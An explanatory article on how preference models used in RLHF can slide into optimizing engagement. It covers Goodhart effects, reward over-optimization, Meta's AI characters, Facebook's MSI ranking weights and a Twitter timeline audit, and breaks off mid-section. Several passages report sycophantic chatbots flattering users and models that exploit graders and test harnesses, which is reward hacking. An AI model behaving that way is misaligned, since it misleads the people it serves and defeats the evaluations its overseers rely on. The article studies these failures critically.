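# When models of human preference become optimizers of engagement and virality

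## What preference models predict, and how approval differs from attention

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of several outputs people will prefer. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of replies, then use its score to steer a chatbot toward replies that people are likely to approve of. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and is a standard step in building chatbots. Social media companies train similar models on clicks, replies, shares and return visits. These models predict what will hold people's attention, and a system that optimizes for their scores gets more attention, whether or not anyone approves of the result.

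A model that predicts approval and one that predicts attention can have the same architecture, take the same input and return the same sort of number. A company can therefore switch from one to the other without rewriting much code, and outsiders will struggle to notice the switch.

### From a choice to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert describes preference data as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want. An annotator produces this data by reading a prompt and two replies and picking the better reply. In an accompanying lecture, *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, Lambert uses a prompt that asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One reply explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than others. The other mentions light and the atmosphere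 "and stuff". The annotator picks the explanation, and the labeled pair becomes one item of training data.

To turn many such choices into a score, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p, always positive, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network more naturally produces numbers that run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so developers write each strength as the exponential of a score r. The formula then becomes

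P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

When two replies have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. The chance rises to 73% if the first reply scores one point higher, and to 88% if it scores two points higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions. A reply that scores 3 is therefore predicted to be preferred over one that scores 2, but the scores don't measure whether either reply is good.

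A preference model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, r, at the end of the reply. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen reply scores well above the rejected one (0.13 for a two-point lead) and large when it scores well below (2.13 for a two-point deficit). Lambert treats this setup as an approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use.

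Any model whose score serves to train or select another model's outputs is a reward model, and a preference model is one kind. The simplest way to use the score is rejection sampling: generate perhaps 10 to 30 replies to each prompt, keep the ones that score highest, and fine-tune the chatbot on those. Best-of-N sampling skips the fine-tuning and just shows the user the winner. Reinforcement learning goes further and adjusts the chatbot directly, so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The usual objective is

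average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y a reply, π the chatbot in training and π₀ the chatbot before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution of replies has moved from the old one, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

### The same network with a different label

Replace the annotator with a server log and the same network becomes an engagement predictor: a classifier that estimates the chance that a person will click, reply, share or come back. For each output the log holds a 1 if the person did so and a 0 otherwise. With s for that label and u for the model's score, training lowers

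−[s × log σ(u) + (1 − s) × log(1 − σ(u))]

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built both preference models and user signal models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both kinds start from Llama 3.1, Meta's openly released language model, and take as input the system prompt, the character's instructions, the conversation so far and a candidate reply. Meta trained the preference models on annotators' choices, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and the signal models on traces of real users' reactions. One signal model, p(continue), estimates the chance that the user carries on the conversation within ten minutes. The team mostly built the signal models on the version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, rather than 70 billion, because the smaller version fitted the data well enough.

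Both loss functions are binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification. Bradley-Terry training applies it to the difference between two scores, and the engagement classifier applies it to a single score. A developer could train on engagement without changing the Bradley-Terry code or any later step by pairing two replies to the same prompt, one after which the user stayed and one after which the user left, and labeling the first "chosen".

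Some user signals express approval rather than engagement, though. A thumbs-up is a judgment, even if hasty, and so is a heart, which Meta has also experimented with predicting. A further message is much harder to interpret. The user might be delighted, or might be asking again because the first answer failed.

### Who judges, when, and knowing what

An approval target is an objective built from people's judgments that an output is good, while an engagement target is built from what people do with the output. Discussions of chatbots and feeds often confuse these with virality (the spread of an item from person to person), persuasion, and the recipient's long-term welfare. It helps to ask who judges in each case, when, and what they know at that point.

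| Target | Who judges | When | What the judge knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A rater or user who compares or scores outputs | Right after reading | The output, plus whatever the judge can check |
| Engagement | Nobody has to; a log records behavior | Seconds to days later | Sometimes only a headline or the latest reply |
| Virality | Each person in a chain, deciding whether to pass the item on | Hours to weeks | The item, and a guess about what friends will make of it |
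| Persuasion | Nobody; researchers compare the person's view before and after | Right after exposure, sometimes again later | Mostly the case that the persuader chose to make |
| Long-term welfare | The person looking back, or a measure of health, skill or relationships | Weeks to years | The consequences |

Experiments on sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests, show that approval and welfare can differ. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The same people rated the sycophantic models higher for quality,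 according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. A preference model trained on those ratings would learn to favor flattery. The experiments measured harm to people's intentions after one conversation, not damage to their friendships.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in which approval, the desire to return and welfare did not move together. The researchers made five versions of one Llama model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adjusting its internal activations. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to an assigned version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Over the same month,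 participants grew more attached, reporting more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Among all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warm versions brought no discernible gain in emotional or social health.

The "engaging" score in that study is a rating, so it measures approval. The study also fixed how often people talked, so it never recorded anyone choosing to come back. Its evidence of wanting comes from reported sadness and from plans to seek AI company in future. The result is still directly relevant to how developers collect preferences, because most of them ask for ratings after a single session, when the warm versions look best.

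Ordinary cases pull the remaining pairs apart.

- **Approval and engagement:** a reply that settles a tax question earns full marks and ends the conversation.
- **Approval and virality:** nobody forwards that tax answer, while a clip of a politician falling off a stage goes everywhere.
- **Engagement and virality:** people read about an embarrassing illness for an hour and share none of it.
- **Approval and persuasion:** a voter can detest an attack ad and still think less of its target.
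- **Engagement and persuasion:** someone may argue with a chatbot all evening and leave with the same opinion.
- **Virality and persuasion:** a foolish argument can travel far because everyone who passes it on is mocking it.
- **Virality and welfare:** a false rumor that a bank is failing spreads quickly and costs the people who act on it.
- **Persuasion and welfare:** a good sales pitch can talk a family into a loan it can't repay.

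Several of these splits reflect a distinction between stated preference, what people say they want when asked, and revealed preference, what observers infer from behavior. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying (2026)* reports a gap between what people say they want from an AI and what a sycophantic one gives them. By the end of the study, participants were nearly as likely to take personal problems to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family. It is a philosophical question which preference is the real one, and some researchers have built formal models of people whose preferences conflict. Relying on an engagement predictor means accepting revealed preference by default, because the predictor's data cover only behavior.

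Approval ratings can miss long-term harm. They assume that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time, as Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google. Their examples include a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. A rating at the end of a session could not have detected that loss. The paper synthesizes other people's findings and tests no reward model, and Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training methods are only one cause of such harms. But it does show why approval shouldn't be the gold standard for judging engagement. Both are proxies for what benefits users, though approval is usually the better one.

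### Three routes from approval to attention

A company that starts with an approval target can end up with an engagement target by changing the labels, changing how it decides what to release, or using an approval score for a purpose it wasn't built for.

Changing the question annotators answer can be enough to change the labels. Nie and colleagues had Meta's annotators compare pairs of replies in the usual way, but rank them by how engaging they were. The resulting model is still technically a preference model trained on human judgments, but those judgments are predictions of what will hold attention. A company can also keep its annotators' instructions the same and add a second score, learned from user behavior, to the reward.

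Suppose that a tenant asks how to get a deposit back. Reply A sets out the whole procedure. Reply B gives most of it and hints at a trick that landlords hate. On a scale from 0 to 1, A has an approval score of 0.8 and a 0.40 chance that the tenant continues the conversation. B has 0.6 and 0.70. Let the reward be

reward = approval + w × chance of continuing

A wins by 0.8 to 0.6 when w = 0 and by 1.00 to 0.95 when w = 0.5. The rewards are equal when 0.30w = 0.20, so B wins once w exceeds about 0.67, and at w = 1 it leads by 1.30 to 1.20. The training process then favors B, even though both predictors were accurate and the tenant would still say that A was the better answer.

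The value of w means little by itself, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero and their spread depends on the data and the training. If the same two approval scores were half as large, at 0.4 and 0.3, B would win once w reached 0.33. An auditor who found "w = 0.5" in a configuration file couldn't tell which reply the system favored without also knowing the spread of the scores.

A company can also select for engagement when it decides which model version to release, even if the reward measures only approval. It does this if it runs an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results, and keeps the versions that raise usage. Meta tested every model update this way, typically with 10% of traffic on each version for one week. It reported breadth, which is roughly how regularly users engage at all, and depth, which is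 how much they engage once they have started. The team also chose one reinforcement learning method over another partly because it raised breadth by 1.52%. Picking the best of a few versions is weak selection compared with thousands of training steps, but the effect accumulates because each winner becomes the starting point for the next round. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being (2026)*, a position paper, names retention goals and usage-based pricing among the pressures that reinforce short-term training signals.

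The third route is to reuse an approval score as a forecast of popularity. Meta couldn't feed usage statistics directly into gradient-based training, so it used a preference model as the main substitute. The team also tracked how often that model scored a new version's replies higher than the old version's, as an early sign of how the A/B test would go. Meta's isn't a pure case, since its raters were already ranking for engagingness, but the same logic would apply to a model trained on helpfulness. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that the preference score correlated strongly with predictions of whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. The reuse looks harmless as long as such a correlation holds, but optimization tends to break it.

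### Why stronger selection makes a proxy worse

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, credits the popular wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, which people often confuse with it. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new data of the same kind. An over-optimized chatbot scores better even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted. Raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to represent is called reward hacking.

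The classic measurement is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human raters. Smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. The researchers then optimized a chatbot against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, flattened and fell. For best-of-N sampling the curve fitted

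gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and past α/β the optimized chatbot does worse than the one they started with. (Reinforcement learning gave a similar shape, with log d in place of the last d.) Larger proxies failed more gently. The formula came from tests with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and went on to predict a run with 60,000.

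Part of the mechanism is plain arithmetic. Treat the proxy score as true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and averaging zero. Then

expected true quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise vary equally, a reply that scores 1 has an expected quality of 0.5, so the proxy overstates its quality by 0.5. A reply that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, so the overstatement is 2. Choosing the best of more candidates yields higher scores, but on average half of each extra point is noise. This is regressional Goodhart, one of four types in a taxonomy that Gao and colleagues take from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

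That arithmetic alone makes quality improve more slowly than the proxy suggests, but it never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the downturn on the extremal kind, in which optimization pushes outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy rewards length, even in answers far longer than any it was trained on. In the causal kind, length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding adds length without adding quality. The adversarial kind requires a model that actively manipulates its proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but that caveat is now out of date, since Lambert describes current models exploiting graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

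More recent work asks how much optimization a given amount of data can bear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

with M the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. So the budget should grow with the logarithm of the data: below that a developer leaves improvement unclaimed, and above it the chatbot starts to exploit the proxy's errors. They tested the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation for their smallest proxy. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the experiment is better at ruling out faster growth than at fixing the exact form. The returns are meager either way. Five hundred times as much data multiplies √log M by about 1.4. The raters were again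 simulated, and the tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled replies, without any actual reinforcement learning. For best-of-N and related methods, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* reports a proof that the rise and later decline is inevitable across a broad class.

It is less settled how much the KL penalty, the usual safeguard, helps. Lambert calls it the main control in practice. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup it worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

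Version 12 of Meta's character model beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts according to the reward model trained on user traffic, where successful versions had scored 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, gave it a win rate of only 43.7%. In an A/B test with live users, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed it into regions where the reward model was unreliable, and they capped later win rates at 65%. This was one test of one version, but a model optimized too hard for predicted engagement ended up with less engagement. They also decided against using the user-signal models directly in reinforcement learning. For instance, people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when thanks and goodbyes are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learns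 to reward flattery.

All of these results concern the gap between a predictor and its own labels. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't cover a second gap, between the labels and what people actually intend. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More data narrows only the first gap. A large platform can log far more reactions than any company could pay annotators to produce, so it can optimize harder against its engagement predictor before the predictions stop matching users' reactions. In the tenant's case, a better predictor of whether the user continues makes the system choose Reply B more reliably.

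## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking

In January 2018 Facebook adopted a new target for its News Feed, the personalized list of posts that users see when they open the app. The company said it wanted people to have more "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family. Its staff measured this with a weighted count of likes, emoji reactions, comments, reshares and similar actions, which they called MSI. Facebook was therefore still using people's actions to estimate what they valued. Most of the public detail comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021.

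### From minutes to interactions

For years Facebook's feed had favored posts that people seemed likely to like, comment on or share. In 2015 the company added reading time, because its surveys had found that a post could matter to people who never reacted to it (Yu and Tas, 2015, *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*). In a recorded deposition shown to jurors in New Mexico in March 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" until the company moved to other metrics during 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*).

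Zuckerberg presented the 2018 change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Fortune (2018) soon reported a drop of roughly 5%. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a less public motive, based on leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff never worked out why, but they feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, since someone who enjoys talking to friends on Facebook may well come back more often.

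The team had just over a month to choose the weights. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how they interacted. Many placed little value on reshares of their posts, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts their authors would write. The value of a comment therefore depended partly on how well comments kept people posting, which is again an engagement target.

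Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society objected that the surveys, as the documents describe them, didn't cover the words, pictures or videos that people post. I think this is the most serious gap in the design.

 A long insult earned as many points as a long message of condolence.

### Scoring two posts

These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
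| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 (Hagey and Horwitz give 30) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. It then multiplied the total by a number that depended on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

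MSI counts interactions after they happen, but Facebook has to choose which posts to show beforehand. Merrill and Oremus (2021) explain in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook's software therefore predicted how likely each post was to produce each kind of interaction, and combined the predictions with many other factors into one score per post for each user. The score is a weighted sum, like the reward in the tenant's case, but with more terms.

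Facebook counted an emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, four at some point in 2018, and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

Take two invented posts, and suppose that Facebook predicts what will happen if it shows each of them to 1,000 friends of the person posting. A photo of a puppy would get 120 likes, 30 love reactions and 6 significant comments. A political post would get 30 likes, 60 angry reactions, 4 significant comments and 10 reshares without text. With a multiplier of 1 for friends, and the other weights fixed at their 2018 values, the scores are:

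| Reaction weights | Puppy photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 450 | 500 |
| All 4 | 420 | 440 |
| All 1.5 | 345 | 290 |
| Love 2, angry 0 | 360 | 200 |

The political post leads until 2020 and then falls well behind. But if it drew ten significant comments instead of four, it would score 380 under the final weights and lead again, even though angry reactions would earn it no points. People who click the angry emoji are often also willing to write a five-word comment.

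In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, low-quality news and toxic political posts. Some users also clicked the angry face to show that they disliked a post, as Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged, even though this led Facebook to show more posts of the same kind. Critics thought the press made too much of the angry emoji. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that Facebook had given all the new reactions the same extra weight, and the Cato Institute noted that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". They were right about the totals. At five points each, the 11 billion weekly love reactions in one 2020 document come to 55 billion points, and the 429 million angry ones to about 2 billion. But a ranking compares individual posts, and angry reactions weren't spread evenly over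 them.

### Predicting the chain of reshares

Facebook also used a component that staff called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's place in a user's feed if people further down the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In simplified form,

score = points expected from this viewer + (chance that this viewer reshares × points expected further down the chain)

The hypothetical political post gets 10 reshares per 1,000 views, a 1% chance per view. If each reshare leads to another 100 points of activity, the post gains 1,000 points, raising its score under the early 2018 weights from 500 to 1,500. The puppy photo stays at 450 because nobody reshares it. Without the points from angry reactions, the political post would still score 1,200.

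This component predicted virality. It could place a post near the top of a user's feed because strangers were likely to argue about it later, regardless of what that user thought of it. It also seemed inconsistent with Facebook's own survey, in which many people said they put little value on reshares of their posts.

### Outrage, publishers and parties

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. The fall in comments slowed, and in most places more people used the app each day. The documents are less clear about time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, but according to a 2019 note cited by Metz, people spent longer looking at their feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed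 users in the summer of 2018, many felt the quality of their feeds had gone down.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. In November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and found the same pattern when checking 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is only a correlation, and important bad news would produce it under any ranking system, but it suggests that publishers had something to gain from provoking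 readers.

Political parties told Facebook that they had responded to this incentive. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. An internal report from April 2019 collected these complaints, along with similar ones from Taiwan and India. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks, and nobody seems to have checked the Polish estimate against the posts. But parties in several countries described the same pressure, even though this meant admitting to negative campaigning. Outside evidence also supported their account. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that articles on abortion, religion and guns had gained from the change.

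The best evidence comes from Facebook's decision to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other weights at around the same time, so this change may not explain the whole effect. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company had to choose between a less toxic feed and an active one.

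### What Facebook changed, and what it refused

Staff had proposed cutting the weight of angry reactions more than a year earlier, in July 2019. The company dropped a worldwide version of the change at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", because Facebook didn't want to value some emotions more than others.

Facebook usually demoted a bad post by halving its score, which made no practical difference to the posts with the highest scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion.

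Other proposals dealt with reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which are reshared posts shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI for political and health posts, after tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. By her account he was open to testing it, but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for interactions that people value, but was now treating a fall in MSI as a reason to reject a change meant to improve what people saw.

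Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post, describes a plan to test the wider version anyway in countries at risk of violence. For a month, 3% of users in most of these countries would get one of three changes, and 1% would serve as a control group. One change removed the downstream prediction for all posts, another slowed posts that were spreading quickly from person to person, and the third demoted posts that were two or more reshares from their source. Staff liked these measures because they didn't require anyone to judge a post's content. The software that identified political posts missed many of them in those countries, so a fix limited to political posts would have missed those posts too.

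In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. It later reduced the visibility of news more generally, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

### Meta's reply and the limits of leaked research

Facebook disputed reporters' accounts of why it made the change and what effects it had. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, told staff that research on well-being had "heavily driven" the change, in a memo that *Whistle-Blower to Accuse Facebook of Contributing to Jan. 6 Riot, Memo Says* (Isaac, 2021) reprints in full. Clegg accepted that users became more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. But he argued that American polarization began decades before social media, and that it had fallen in some countries where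 many people use Facebook. A spokeswoman said that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had run three tests before the launch.

Clegg's argument about polarization is a good reply to people who blame Facebook for the state of American politics. Most of the internal research made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded provocative posts and that publishers and political parties noticed. Long-term trends in polarization aren't much evidence for or against that claim.

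In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) also accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations, and said that a company can reasonably reject a researcher's idea if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The complaint about selection has some merit, since Haugen chose which files to take and reporters chose what to quote from them. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 of the files in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but left out two parts of a series on MSI because they contained sensitive information. Some of the files are one employee's opinion, with colleagues disagreeing in the comments. Stepanov's memo is her summary of what Zuckerberg said in a meeting.

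The leaks are good evidence of what the weights were and of what staff told executives and when, but much weaker evidence of how the ranking changed users' opinions or well-being. Controlled comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds are more useful for that. Meta is better placed than anyone to do such research, but the leaks may have made it less willing. Hughes and Swift reported in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (2026) that Zuckerberg asked senior managers in September 2021 whether the company should stop studying mental health harms to its users.

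### Evidence from the courts

Court cases in 2025 and 2026 added some evidence about Meta's goals after 2018. In a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, a lawyer for the plaintiff showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, the Daily Journal reported. Zuckerberg testified that increasing time on Instagram wasn't the company's goal. The milestones are usage forecasts for Instagram, not ranking weights, so they don't show what Facebook's feed was optimizing. Proof that Meta wanted engagement wouldn't settle the case either. Law professor Eric Goldman said in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) that Meta's desire for engagement was never in dispute, and that the plaintiffs had to prove addiction and harm in a sense that the law recognizes.

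More direct evidence about MSI came from the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta over its dominance of social networking, which a federal court dismissed in November 2025. The court found that people by then spent only 17% of their time on Facebook on content from friends, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. At the trial, a lawyer for the commission questioned Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, about a 2021 experiment. Feiner, who covered the hearing for *The Verge*, reported that the experiment had led users to share more original content, which was one of MSI's goals. But people then spent less time on the app and opened it less often, and their MSI score fell. The lawyer suggested that this would be bad for Facebook because it could show fewer ads. Alison suggested instead that users might have missed posts they cared about even more, such as those from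 a support group.

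## Twitter's engagement ranking compared with what users say they want

Facebook's leaked documents contain a lot of detail about what the company counted, but little about whether people wanted the posts they got. In February 2023, academic researchers asked users of Twitter, now X, that question one tweet at a time.

Twitter then ranked its personalized timeline by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying, watching a video or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", so the ranking wasn't based purely on what held attention. Users who disliked the ranking could switch to a chronological timeline, which gave the researchers a natural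 comparison.

### One person, two timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American adults from a website for paid online tasks. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their personalized timeline, while covering the page so that the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements and private tweets.

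Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said how angry, anxious, happy or sad the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether it was about a political or social issue. If it was, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it made them think better or worse of people on the left and on the right. To measure stated preference, the researchers asked whether participants wanted to see tweets like this one when using Twitter, with "yes", "indifferent" and "no" as the possible answers.

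The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part once in each of four waves. Removing those who failed attention checks left 1,730 pairs of timelines. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines (Milli et al., 2023, preprint supplement).

Emotional tweets tend to get more engagement, but in older research that might only mean that people like to follow emotional accounts. The audit addressed this problem by comparing two timelines for the same person, so the list of followed accounts was the same for both. The personalized timeline could also include tweets from accounts the person didn't follow, so the audit tested Twitter's whole selection process, not just the order of tweets.

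### Angrier politics that people wanted slightly less

These are the main effects of the engagement ranking, compared with the chronological timeline, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

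The personalized timeline also contained more partisan tweets and more attacks by one side on the other, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading its tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The researchers found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4 label the tweet authors' emotions and politics instead.

Milli and colleagues expected the engagement ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, because a company that tests whether its product brings people back should learn to leave them in a good mood. Readers of the engagement-ranked tweets did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

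Standard deviations can make these differences sound larger than they were. People wanted most of the tweets they saw in either timeline. According to the raw averages in the supplement, the share of tweets attacking the other side rose from 8.5% to 11.6%, an increase of more than a third, but most tweets still contained no such attacks. Satisfaction with political tweets changed less, falling by 0.065 on a scale from −1 for "no" to +1 for "yes". That is equivalent to about one political tweet in fifteen going from "yes" to "indifferent".

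Twitter's elaborate prediction system chose political tweets that pleased people less than the latest ones did. Across all tweets, the system did slightly better than chronological order, so the gain presumably came from tweets about other subjects. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a developer who judged it by that measure would have considered it a clear success.

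The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating twenty tweets in a row isn't much like scrolling. The audit also compared the timelines only at single moments. Over months, people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so tweets from those accounts start to appear in their chronological timelines too. That would tend to make the two timelines more alike and the measured effects too small.

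### A feed built from the survey answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted more like it, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets they had collected. With only three possible scores, many tweets were bound to tie, so they broke ties at random.

Compared with the engagement ranking, this approval-based timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan tweets and attacks. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. The new timeline also didn't measurably improve how readers felt about their opponents, relative to the engagement ranking.

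This result counts against the hope that asking people what they want will cure polarization, since people apparently don't mind hostility aimed at the other side. The engagement ranking wasn't neutral either. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that, for far-left participants, Twitter boosted tweets from far-left accounts they followed by about 22%, though the estimate is rough because there were only 51 such participants.

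When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that didn't attack the other side, hostile content fell sharply and people no longer saw more tweets from their own side. With this rule, the designer as well as the user decides what belongs in the feed. The test also drew on a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. With thousands of candidates, a platform might find polite tweets from the other side that people would be glad to see.

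### Why a longer visit can be a worse one

People may keep reading tweets they would rather not see, so what they read may not show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user as having two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective one that thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. It compares the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

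In the model, a user looks at posts one at a time. Each post gives the reflective self an average value v while that self is still interested, and looking at it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", a post draws in the impulsive self, which moves on to the next post before the reflective self can object.

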